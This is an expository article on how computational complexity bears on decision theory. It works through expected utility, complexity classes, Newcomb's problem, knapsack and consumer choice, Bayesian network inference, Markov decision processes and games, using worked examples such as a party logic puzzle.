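# Computational difficulty and decision theory

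## What makes a decision easy or hard to compute?

Decision theory studies how someone with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Its orthodox form describes an idealised chooser who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main developers of that form, discussed some of its problems in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), including the case of a bet on a remote digit of π. The digits of π follow from its definition, so the idealised chooser is certain of all of them. An ordinary person who wants to comply fully with the theory must therefore compute the digit before betting, which, Savage wrote, "would really be wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize". He asked whether a better theory was possible, "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would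 "entail paradox".

The philosopher Ian Hacking, who used this passage as the epigraph to a paper, remarked that the problem is general. It arises not only with π but whenever something follows from a person's knowledge, by arithmetic or logic, and the person has not yet worked it out. The problem comes from assuming that people know everything that follows from what they know, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience.

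Savage's bet raises the wider question of whether what it is rational to do changes when the best choice is too hard for anyone to work out. On one view it does, so a decision theory has to treat the difficulty of choosing as one of the factors that determine whether a choice is rational. On the other view, a decision theory only defines the best choice, and finding it is a problem for computer science.

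### Acts, states and payoffs

A choice problem has four parts: the acts open to the chooser, the states the world might be in, a probability for each state, and a utility (a number for how good the result is) for each act in each state. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Acts, states, and outcomes* gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a painting to resell. If they buy it, they gain $20 with probability 0.6 and lose $50 with probability 0.4.

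| Act | Resale at a gain (0.6) | Resale at a loss (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and resell | +$20 | −$50 | −$8 |
| Do not buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column is an average weighted by the probabilities. For buying, it is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 = 12 − 20 = −$8, so leaving the painting alone is better. The better choice depends on the probabilities as much as on the prices. If the chance of a gain were 0.8, buying would be worth 16 − 10 = $6, and the two acts are equally good when the chance is 5/7, or about 0.71.

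Dollars can stand in for utilities here if each dollar matters as much as the last. In general, for an act *a* and states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the expected utility is

EU(*a*) = P(*s*₁) × U(*a*, *s*₁) + … + P(*s*ₙ) × U(*a*, *s*ₙ).

The chapter *Decision Problems* expresses the same idea in terms of functions. An act is a function that assigns a utility to every state, and its expected utility is the mean of that function. In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson give the orthodox rule, which is to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. They call this a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which beliefs and desires are reasonable.

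The rule of maximising expected utility does not require anyone to calculate expected utilities. According to the entry *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com, the theory proposes expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, and rational people need only act as if they were maximising it. The Alignment Forum's *Decision theory* similarly describes maximising expected utility as usually intractable to calculate directly but invaluable as a theoretical concept. Those who want to leave difficulty to computer science start from this distinction between a standard and a procedure, but the distinction does not explain how anyone can meet the standard.

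### Where the computing comes in

A finished table takes little computation to use. With 100 acts and 100 states, it has 10,000 cells, and a computer needs about one multiplication and one addition for each. The hard part is filling in the cells, or working with a table too large to write down.

A decision can be hard to compute because the probabilities are hard to calculate. An engineer may know how often each of 30 parts fails and want to know the chance that the whole machine fails. If each part either works or fails, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The direct method is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the machine fails. Shortcuts exist for some machines, but no known shortcut works for every arrangement of parts.

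Even when chance plays no part, a person may be unable to tell what an act will lead to. A chess player sees the whole board and knows all the rules, which together determine whether a given move can force a win, but the player may still be unable to work out the answer. Savage's bet is similar, since arithmetic alone determines whether a stake on the digit 7 pays.

There may be too many acts to go through. A foundation that can fund any selection from 50 proposals has 2⁵⁰ possible selections, about a quadrillion, and each is an act with its own row in the table. Pricing one selection and estimating its benefit may take only a moment, but searching all the rows for the best one takes much longer.

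Finally, some choices depend on what somebody else will do, who may also be computing a decision. A bidder in an auction wants to predict a rival's bid, while the rival is trying to predict the bidder's. Predicting the rival's bid may then take as much computation as the rival's own reasoning, and the bidder may also have to work out what the rival predicts.

### Two meanings of "decision problem"

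Decision theorists call the painting example a decision problem, but computer scientists use that phrase for a family of yes-or-no questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists some standard cases. One is whether a given whole number is prime. Another is the travelling salesman problem: given a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget, is there a tour that visits every city once and returns to its start within the budget? Here, "choice problem" will mean the decision theorist's sense and "yes-or-no problem" the computer scientist's.

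A yes-or-no problem is a family of questions, and difficulty in the technical sense is a property of methods that must work for every question in the family. A single question, such as "Is 7 the digit of π in the millionth place?", isn't hard in this sense, because a very short program answers it correctly, either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no".

To connect the two senses, one can ask whether any act has an expected utility of at least some threshold *b*, instead of asking which act is best. This turns the problem into a yes-or-no question, as the salesman's budget does for finding the shortest tour. Suppose the expected utilities are whole numbers between 0 and a million. Asking first about 500,000, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, finds the highest attainable value in 20 questions. A fast method for the yes-or-no problem therefore gives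 a fast method for finding that value. If the yes-or-no problem is hard, so is finding the value, since anyone who knew it could immediately answer the question for any threshold.

### Running time

An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step without judgement. Its running time is the number of basic steps it takes, which computer scientists measure against the length of the input. They normally use the worst case, the input of a given length on which the algorithm takes the most steps.

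The length of an input differs from the size of the number it denotes, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford entry illustrates the difference with two old procedures. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers have a common factor greater than 1, and it needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit. Trial division looks for a number's factors by testing every smaller number in turn, so the count of divisions grows with the number itself. A numeral of 60 binary digits fits on one line, yet it can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Similarly, Savage's digit of π, the one in place 10¹⁰⁰, can be named in a few characters, but with known methods the work of reaching a digit grows at least in proportion to its place.

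Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trial division runs in exponential time, because each additional binary digit roughly doubles the work. The table below shows how quickly these two kinds of growth diverge on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The right-hand column gives the time needed to try every subset of *n* items.

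| Number of items (*n*) | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000008 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 0.0001 seconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The last figure is roughly three thousand times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps little, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. The foundation could just about search all its options by brute force with 50 proposals, but not with 100, whatever its budget for computers.

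A better algorithm can greatly reduce the time a problem takes, but large cases may still be impractical. The obvious way to solve the travelling salesman problem is to check every order of the cities. For 20 cities there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. In 1962 Richard Bellman showed how to build the best tour from the best partial tours, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ × *n*² steps for *n* cities. At the same speed, this method takes less than half a second for 20 cities but about 130,000 years for 60.

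In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to the suspicion that computational difficulty concerns only engineers. He grants that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds of computing time would concern only them. But he argues that the gaps complexity theory deals with are so wide that they amount to differences of kind, like the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

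Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, as Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965. This definition only roughly matches what people can compute in practice. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless, and one that takes 2 to the power 0.000001*n* steps runs in exponential time but would do well on any input of ordinary size. Such cases are rare among the problems that people have studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report very few polynomial-time problems for which further work has not brought the exponent below 7.

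The reliance on the worst case is a more serious limit for anyone interested in choosers. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrates this with the video game Tetris. Certain questions about how many lines a player can complete with a given sequence of blocks are hard in the worst case. The proof translates hard logic puzzles into sequences of blocks, so it doesn't show how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players meet. Similarly, checking an arbitrary set of sentences for consistency may be infeasible, but a set small enough to hold in working memory is easy to check. A hardness result about a kind of choice problem rules out a fast method that always finds the best act, though sometimes only if certain widely believed conjectures hold. There may still be a fast method that usually finds the best act, or that finds one nearly as good.

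### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is in P, though no one proved this until the early 2000s.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. A completed jigsaw is easy to check, however long it took to assemble, and so is a claim that a particular tour is within the salesman's budget. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is the most famous open question in the field, and Aaronson reports that nearly all specialists work on the assumption that they differ.

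A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some NP-hard problems are themselves in NP. These are called NP-complete, and they include the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If a choice problem is NP-hard, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of it unless P equals NP.

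#P (read "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. Here the task is to find how many solutions there are, rather than whether there is one. It matters to decision theory because probabilities are often counts in disguise. Suppose a bet pays out if a certain logical formula about 20 fair coin tosses comes out true. The chance of winning is the number of sequences of heads and tails that make the formula true, divided by 2²⁰. Counting them is at least as hard as telling whether there are any.

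PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can reuse its memory, it may run for an exponentially long time without needing more. PSPACE contains all of NP, and its typical problems concern games of limited length, where a good first move must leave a good reply to every move the opponent might make. No one has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P, although hardly anyone doubts it.

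### Problems that no algorithm solves

All the problems so far can be solved by some algorithm, even if it is impossibly slow. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however much time and memory the machine has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable, by showing that any program meant to solve it could be used to construct a case that the program fails to answer correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts that he obtained a corollary about first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some": no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid.

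Undecidability, like hardness, is a property of a family of problems rather than of its individual members. Many programs obviously halt and many obviously run forever, but no single method can correctly determine whether each possible program halts. So if an act's payoff may depend on whether some arbitrary program halts, no algorithm can fill in every such decision table.

Adding one condition can turn an undecidable problem into one that is decidable but slow to solve. Aaronson describes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. No procedure can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a standard system of axioms. Gödel asked about proofs of at most *n* symbols. A machine can decide whether such a proof exists by searching through every string up to that length, but for *n* = 1,000 the stars would be gone before it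 finished. In modern terms, this limited problem is NP-complete, so whether a method much faster than brute force exists is again the question of whether P equals NP.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem requires only trivial arithmetic, but philosophers still disagree about the answer. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the standard version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor has examined the chooser and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. The chooser knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

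| Act | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The difficulty is in choosing the probabilities to put at the head of the columns. In the painting example, the same pair of probabilities served for both acts, because buying the painting neither affects the market nor indicates what it will do. Savage's formula relies on roughly this kind of independence between acts and states. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum presents Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory as an improvement on Savage's for cases in which the probabilities of the states depend on the act.

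Evidential decision theory weights each payoff by the probability of the state given that the chooser performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds of chooser. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

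Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the chooser's probability *q* that the million is there is the same for both choices. Taking one box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. The theories give different answers because the choice is evidence about the contents of the box but does not cause them.

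Accounts of Newcomb's problem usually leave out how the predictor works. Neal argues that statistical patterns among people would be enough for moderate accuracy, but that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The predictor would then be running a computation that simulates another computation, and it would have to finish before anyone fills the boxes. Neal's version also gives the chooser ample time, with pencil and paper, and requires that nothing the chooser knows or works out while deliberating should change the probability that the prediction is right, given the act. A chooser with a computer powerful enough to run the predictor's program could break that condition by working out the prediction before choosing.

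## How hard are the problems that standard decision theory sets?

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what makes an act best. For many ordinary choices, everyone agrees on what makes an act best, but finding that act can take an impossible amount of work. Computer scientists and economists have sorted many of these choices into the classes of difficulty described above, and one of the simplest is shopping on a budget.

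### Choosing a bundle

Suppose a shopper has a budget of 10 and three items to choose from.

| Item | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 4 |

A natural rule is to buy the item with the best value per unit of cost, then the next best, and so on. Someone who follows it buys A and has 4 left, which is too little for B or C, so the total value is 30. Buying B and C instead uses the whole budget and yields 40.

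This is a small case of the knapsack problem. The input is a list of items with costs and values, a budget and a target. The question is whether some selection costs no more than the budget and is worth at least the target. The problem is NP-complete, and a version of it appears in Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems.

A cleverer method than checking every selection is to fill in a table with a column for each budget from 0 to 10 and a row for each item. Each row makes one more item available, and each entry is the best value attainable within that budget. With A alone, the entry is 0 for budgets below 6 and 30 from 6 upwards. Adding B raises the entry for a budget of 5 from 0 to 20. Adding C raises the entry for a budget of 10 from 30 to 40, because buying C leaves 5 to spend, and the previous row shows that the best value for a budget of 5 is 20. With 100 items and a budget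 of 10,000, the table has about a million cells, which a computer fills in an instant.

This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns how running time grows with the length of the input. A budget of 60 binary digits would need a table with about 10¹⁸ columns. The hard cases of knapsack therefore involve very large or very precise numbers, which households rarely encounter.

Even with such numbers, a shopper who will accept slightly less than the best can choose quickly. Suppose there are 100 items, each affordable on its own, and the shopper rounds every value down to a multiple of one ten-thousandth of the largest value. Rounding loses less than one ten-thousandth of the largest value per item, so less than 1 per cent of it in total. The best bundle is worth at least as much as the most valuable item, so the loss is also less than 1 per cent of the best bundle's value. Measured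 in units of one ten-thousandth of the largest value, the rounded values are whole numbers no greater than 10,000. A table of the cheapest way to reach each total value then has about 100 million cells, which a machine performing a billion steps a second can fill in roughly a tenth of a second. Halving the permitted error only doubles the work, so knapsack is about as easy to approximate as an NP-hard problem can be.

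Simple rules of thumb can fall far short of the best choice. For example, a buyer with a budget of 100 may face two items, one that costs 1 and is worth 2, and another that costs 100 and is worth 100. A buyer who picks items by value per unit of cost will buy the first and can then no longer afford the second, ending up with a value of 2 when 100 was possible. Taking either the rule's bundle or the most valuable single item within the budget, whichever is worth more, always secures at least half the optimum.

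### A logic puzzle in a shop

Economists usually describe a consumer as maximising a utility function within a budget. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, examine how hard this is when goods come in whole units. In their simplest version, the input is a list of products with prices, an income, and a table of which features each product has, such as phone calls, e-mail or music. A bundle that covers every feature has utility 1, and any other bundle has utility 0. The problem is to decide whether the consumer can afford a bundle with utility 1. They observe that this is a reinterpretation of set cover, which is NP-complete.

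One can see directly how a logic puzzle fits inside such a choice. Paula, Quentin and Rosa each either came to a party or stayed away, and there are three clues:

1. At least one of Paula and Quentin came.
2. If Paula came, so did Rosa.
3. Quentin and Rosa did not both come.

A shop sells six products at $1 each, and a shopper has $3. Each product stands for a statement about one guest. It has a feature that settles the question about that guest, and a feature for each clue that the statement makes true by itself.

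| Product | Settles | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Clue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula came" | Paula | ✓ | | |
| "Paula stayed away" | Paula | | ✓ | |
| "Quentin came" | Quentin | ✓ | | |
| "Quentin stayed away" | Quentin | | | ✓ |
| "Rosa came" | Rosa | | ✓ | |
| "Rosa stayed away" | Rosa | | | ✓ |

The shopper has six features to cover, three for the guests and three for the clues. Only the two products about a guest cover that guest's feature, so with $3 the shopper must buy exactly one product about each guest. These three products make a complete guest list, and they cover the clue features only if the list makes every clue true. Buying "Paula came", "Quentin stayed away" and "Rosa came" covers everything, and so does the opposite bundle, in which only Quentin came. The other six guest lists each leave a clue uncovered.

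The recipe works for any puzzle whose clues have the form "at least one of these statements is true", as all three do here once reworded. A puzzle with *n* guests and *k* clues becomes a shop with 2*n* products and *n* + *k* features, which a computer can write out quickly. The shopper can reach utility 1 within budget exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for every shop would therefore solve every puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-complete once clues may contain three statements.

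Computer scientists call a translation like this a reduction. It doesn't show that the problem is hard in any particular shop, and anyone can solve this one by hand. Gilboa and colleagues consider the objection that each consumer has only one utility function, and that some utility functions are trivial to maximise. They reply that the utility function contains all the information about what products do, so it changes whenever new products reach the market, and a consumer needs a method that can handle those changes.

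The result also depends on how the problem is written down. A consumer who had a table with the utility of every affordable bundle could find the best one in a single pass. Aaronson notes that low-level details of encoding almost never move a problem between polynomial and exponential time. Using a full table is a larger change, because the table can be exponentially longer than the rule or formula that generates it. Gilboa and colleagues think the formula is the more plausible model of a person, because people can work out what a given bundle would provide but have never imagined every bundle. They prove that the problem remains NP-complete even when the utility formula satisfies the usual assumptions of consumer theory.

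Approximation does not help a consumer with all-or-nothing utility, because any method that guaranteed a fixed fraction of the best utility would still have to find a bundle worth 1 whenever one existed. But the problem is easier if the consumer can overspend, because repeatedly buying the product that adds the most missing features per dollar will get every feature. With 100 features, this costs at most about 5.2 times the minimum.

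Because the problem is in NP, a good bundle is easy to recognise once somebody suggests it. In an example from the same paper, John buys a coffee and a newspaper every morning and believes he can't afford a car. Mary points out that giving up both would pay for a small car at $99 a month, and he changes his habits. She has drawn his attention to a bundle he had overlooked, without telling him any new fact about cars or prices. The paper suggests that this is one reason households copy each other. It also suggests that splitting income into separate budgets, which looks irrational in standard theory, is a sensible shortcut through an intractable problem. Choosing among shortcuts is itself a decision that can be hard.

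### Working out the probabilities

So far the shopper has known what each bundle would bring. Someone who is uncertain about outcomes must also calculate probabilities, often from a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. A full table, listing the probability of every combination of values, has more than a billion entries for 30 yes-or-no variables. If each variable has at most three direct influences, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

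The inference problem is to find the probability of one variable in a network, given observations of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the problem is hard essentially because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. A network can encode the party puzzle with a fair coin toss for each guest, plus variables that record whether each clue is true and whether all of them are. Two of the eight guest lists satisfy the clues, so the probability that all the clues are true is 1/4. For any such puzzle, that probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

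Comparing a probability with a threshold appears to be harder than finding a solution. Its natural class is PP, which contains NP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. Kwisthout and de Campos report in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that inference with a threshold is PP-complete even in networks made up of independent random variables and "and" gates.

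Probabilities can be hard to find even when solutions are easy to find. Roth (1993) proves in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting solutions is intractable for formulas that never use "not", even when every clause is very short. For example, suppose each clause is a clue stating that at least one of two named guests came to a party. The list on which everybody came is a solution, but it is still hard to count all the solutions, and so to find the chance that a random guest list is one of them.

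Few decisions call for exact probabilities, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating probabilities is NP-hard too, whether the estimate must be within a given factor of the true value or within a fixed amount of it. An estimate correct to within a factor of two is zero only when the true value is zero, so it reveals whether the puzzle has a solution.

Even very crude estimates, accurate only to within a fixed error, are enough to solve a puzzle. Suppose a method estimates every conditional probability to within 0.49, and the puzzle is about a party with 100 guests. The solver first uses the method to estimate the probability that the first guest came, given that all the clues are true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is at least 0.01, so some solution has the first guest present. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 0.99, so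 some solution has the first guest absent. The solver records that answer as a further observation and repeats the step for the second guest. After 100 estimates the guest list is complete, and it is a solution if the puzzle has one. Randomised methods cannot make such estimates quickly either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which specialists doubt.

Chakraborty et al. argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that the only kind of relaxation that provably makes the problem easier is counting solutions to within a factor while accepting a small chance of error. Their method still relies on a hypothetical device that answers NP questions, although in practice good satisfiability software can often replace it.

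Restricting the networks works better. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, trace the hardness to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. According to Huggins, Dagum and Luby's randomised algorithm estimates probabilities to within a small factor in polynomial time if, for each value of each variable, the ratio of its highest conditional probability to its lowest is no more than a fixed power of the network's size. For example, if the probability of a fever ranges from 0.05 to 0.6 depending on its causes, the ratio is 12. The party network does not meet this condition, because the coins determine whether each clue is true, so the clues' conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1.

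The remedy does not work for every question about a network. A doctor may want to find the single most probable combination of diseases given the symptoms, which is called the most probable explanation. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating it remains NP-hard even when all the probabilities are bounded away from 0.

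Cognitive scientists often model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Many respond to the objection that such inference is intractable by proposing that the mind approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this response is incomplete. When the task is to find the most probable explanation of the evidence, even finding one whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard. They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and do well in practice, but they attribute this success to a restricted range of inputs, whereas the models are meant to cover all inputs. Modellers should therefore identify the restriction and prove that it makes the problem tractable.

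One restriction known to work is bounded treewidth, which roughly means that the network is close to being a tree. If 30 variables form a chain in which each influences only the next, one can compute exact probabilities by working along the chain with a few multiplications per link, without going through the billion combinations of their values.

### Acting on a signal

A chooser needs probabilities only to pick an act, and a rough idea of them may be enough to pick the right one. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks whether this makes choosing easier. Liu fixes a finite list of states with their prior probabilities, a finite list of acts, and the utilities, which are all positive. Only the process that generates a signal varies. The chooser receives this process as a circuit, a description of a computation that takes the true state and some random bits and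 outputs a string. Given the circuit and the observed string, the chooser must return an act with the highest expected utility. An investor reading a company's accounts is in this position if they know how the company produces the accounts but have no table of how probable each set of accounts would be in each state of the business.

An example with two states and two acts is enough to show the results. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and the utilities are as follows.

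| Act | Patient ill | Patient healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Do not treat | 4 | 10 |

Treating is better when the probability of illness is above 0.4. By Theorem 1, if P differs from PP, a polynomial-time method that always returns an optimal act exists if and only if some act is optimal in every state. Neither act in the table is optimal in every state, so under that assumption there is no such method for this doctor.

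The proof encodes a formula in the medical test. The circuit draws a guest list at random, then gives positive results at rates that would make the probability of illness after a positive result 0.5 if the list satisfies the clues and 0.3 if it doesn't. Positive results are equally common in the two cases, and the doctor sees only the result. If a share *z* of all guest lists satisfies the clues, the probability of illness after a positive result is 0.3 + 0.2*z*, which is above 0.4 exactly when *z* is more than a half. For the party with three guests, *z* is 1/4, so the probability is 0.35 and the doctor should not treat. With hundreds of guests, choosing correctly means solving an instance of a PP-complete problem, except when there is a tie. A small change to the formula can remove ties.

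Liu then asks for only a fraction *c* of the best expected utility, but still requires it after every signal that can occur. Always treating secures 60 per cent without a glance at the test, since at worst the patient is healthy and the doctor gets 6 instead of 10. Never treating secures 40 per cent. In general, write *M*(*s*) for the highest utility that any act has in state *s*. The best fraction that a single fixed act can secure is

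γ = max over acts *a* of [ min over states *s* of U(*a*, *s*) / *M*(*s*) ].

By Theorem 2, if P differs from NP, a deterministic polynomial-time method with guarantee *c* exists if and only if *c* is at most γ. The doctor can guarantee 60 per cent without any computation, but under the same assumption no fast method guarantees 61 per cent.

The proof resembles the argument about crude estimates. It splits a formula into two, one with the first variable set to true and one with it set to false. It then constructs a test that gives a positive result for an ill patient only when random bits satisfy the first formula, and for a healthy patient only when they satisfy the second. If only the second formula has a solution, a positive result proves that the patient is healthy, and treating would achieve just 60 per cent. So if a method with a 61 per cent guarantee selects treatment, this case is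 ruled out, and one can discard the second formula without losing the last solution. Likewise, if the method does not select treatment, one can discard the first. Repeating this for every variable leads to a solution if there is one. In both theorems two possible signals are enough for hardness, so the difficulty does not come from having many possible test results.

Next, Liu drops the demand that the guarantee hold after every signal and asks for a fraction *c* of the best *average* utility. Always treating yields 8 on average and perfect information would yield 10, so the doctor gets 80 per cent while ignoring the signal. By Theorem 3, a deterministic polynomial-time method with guarantee *c* exists if and only if *c* is at most this ratio, the best average without information divided by the average with full information. Theorem 4 extends the result to randomised methods that need to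 succeed only with some fixed probability. Both theorems assume that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in a class called SZK, which is a stronger assumption than that P differs from NP. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two random processes produce nearly the same outputs or almost entirely different ones, and several cryptographic systems rely on the hardness of problems in the class.

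Under this average standard, a bound on the number of possible signals makes the problem tractable for randomised methods. The chooser can run the circuit many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and treat the frequencies as probabilities. For the doctor with two possible signals, Liu's bound is about 4,200 runs per state to achieve 95 per cent of the best average with 99 per cent confidence. With 1,000 possible signals, it is about 437,000. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of signals, so the method becomes intractable when the number of signals is exponential in the size of the circuit.

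Liu's theorems are about a single method that must handle every possible circuit. They are narrower than the abstract, which describes optimal choice as intractable whenever no act is best in every state and so sounds like a claim about nearly all decisions. Liu acknowledges that particular experiments may be easy to interpret. Most medical tests come with published error rates, so applying Bayes' rule to their results takes a few multiplications.

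### Choosing in stages

At each stage of a Markov decision process, the process is in some state, the chooser picks an act and receives a payoff, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the act. The input lists the states, acts, payoffs and probabilities, and the question is whether some policy has an expected total payoff of at least a given target.

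In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis found that a problem's difficulty depends on what the chooser can see. If the chooser always sees the current state, the problem is in P. The chooser can work out the best act in every state at the last stage, use the values of those acts to find the best acts one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. With 1,000 states, 10 acts and 100 stages, this takes about a billion multiplications, or roughly a second of computing.

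A doctor who sees symptoms but never the disease itself has a harder task, because the best treatment may depend on the whole history of symptoms. With two possible observations at each stage, there are over a billion histories after 30 stages. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this partly observed version is PSPACE-complete when the number of stages is no greater than the number of states. If the chooser observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete, because a policy is then a list of acts whose value is quick to check.

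The fast methods for solving fully observed processes need a list of the states. Thirty yes-or-no features can describe over a billion states, so a method that is fast relative to the number of states is slow relative to the number of features.

All these results assume a limit on the number of stages. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that without a limit the partly observed problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such process, whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Trying longer and longer plans will eventually find a successful one if it exists, but otherwise the search never ends, and no general method can determine when to stop.

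If future payoffs are discounted, a planner can compute a nearly optimal policy, at least in principle. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each stage counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Everything after stage 100 is then worth at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or less than 0.0003, so the planner can ignore it. However, whether any policy's value exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable.

### Choosing against an opponent

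PSPACE is also the usual class for games between two players with opposed aims, and comparing it with NP shows how an opponent changes the problem. In the party puzzle, the host controlled the whole guest list and the question was whether *some* list satisfies all the clues, which two lists do. Now suppose the host decides whether Paula comes, then a rival who wants the clues to fail decides about Quentin, and then the host decides about Rosa. If Paula comes, the rival invites Quentin too, and clues 2 and 3 conflict over Rosa. If Paula stays away, the rival keeps Quentin away and clue 1 fails, so the host loses either way.

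The host's question is now whether there is a first choice such that, for every reply, there is a second choice that works. Puzzles with arbitrarily many alternations of "there is" and "for every" are PSPACE-complete. A winning guest list is short and easy to check, but a winning strategy must specify the host's choice after every sequence of replies, and nobody knows how to make all such strategies short and easy to check.

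Roughly, then, choosing alone corresponds to NP and zero-sum games to PSPACE. The first match holds if the expected utility of a proposed act is quick to calculate. When the calculation requires inference in a Bayesian network, checking even a single act can be harder than NP. Chance can also replace the rival. If a coin decides whether Quentin comes, the host can adapt and succeed half the time, but working out the best odds over many rounds of choices and coin tosses is PSPACE-hard, as is the problem of the doctor who sees only symptoms. A short proof that an act reaches a target also need not show that the act is best, which requires showing that no other act reaches a higher target.

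### Avoiding the worst response

Most games have several players whose interests are not wholly opposed. The standard solution for these games is a pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of acts in which each player's act is a best response to the others'. Finding one is intractable in general, so Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) ask in *Avoiding the Worst* whether a much lower standard would make the problem easier. Their standard requires only that no player choose a worst response, an act that does strictly worse than every alternative given what the others do. Meeting it is trivial for one person choosing among ten acts with known payoffs.

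The input is a game in which each player has the same fixed number *m* of acts and circuits compute the payoffs. As with the consumer, a complete table would make the search easy, but for 50 players with two acts each it would have 2⁵⁰ rows. By Theorem 1, for every *m* ≥ 2, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a combination of acts in which no player makes a worst response. Finding one is therefore NP-hard, and counting them is #P-complete. The result was already known for *m* = 2, because avoiding the worse of two acts is the same as choosing the better one.

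The proof can also start from the party. With three acts, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each guest is represented by a team of three players. If every team is unanimous on 0 ("stayed away") or 1 ("came") and the resulting guest list satisfies the clues, each player earns a bonus of 4. Each player also earns a small payoff, the remainder when the sum of the team's acts plus the player's own number (1, 2 or 3) is divided by 3. In every team these remainders are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Without the bonus, one player in each team therefore earns 0 and would earn more by switching to any other act, so that player's act is a worst response. With the bonus, anyone who switches breaks the unanimity and loses the bonus, so everyone is playing a best response. A combination that avoids worst responses therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

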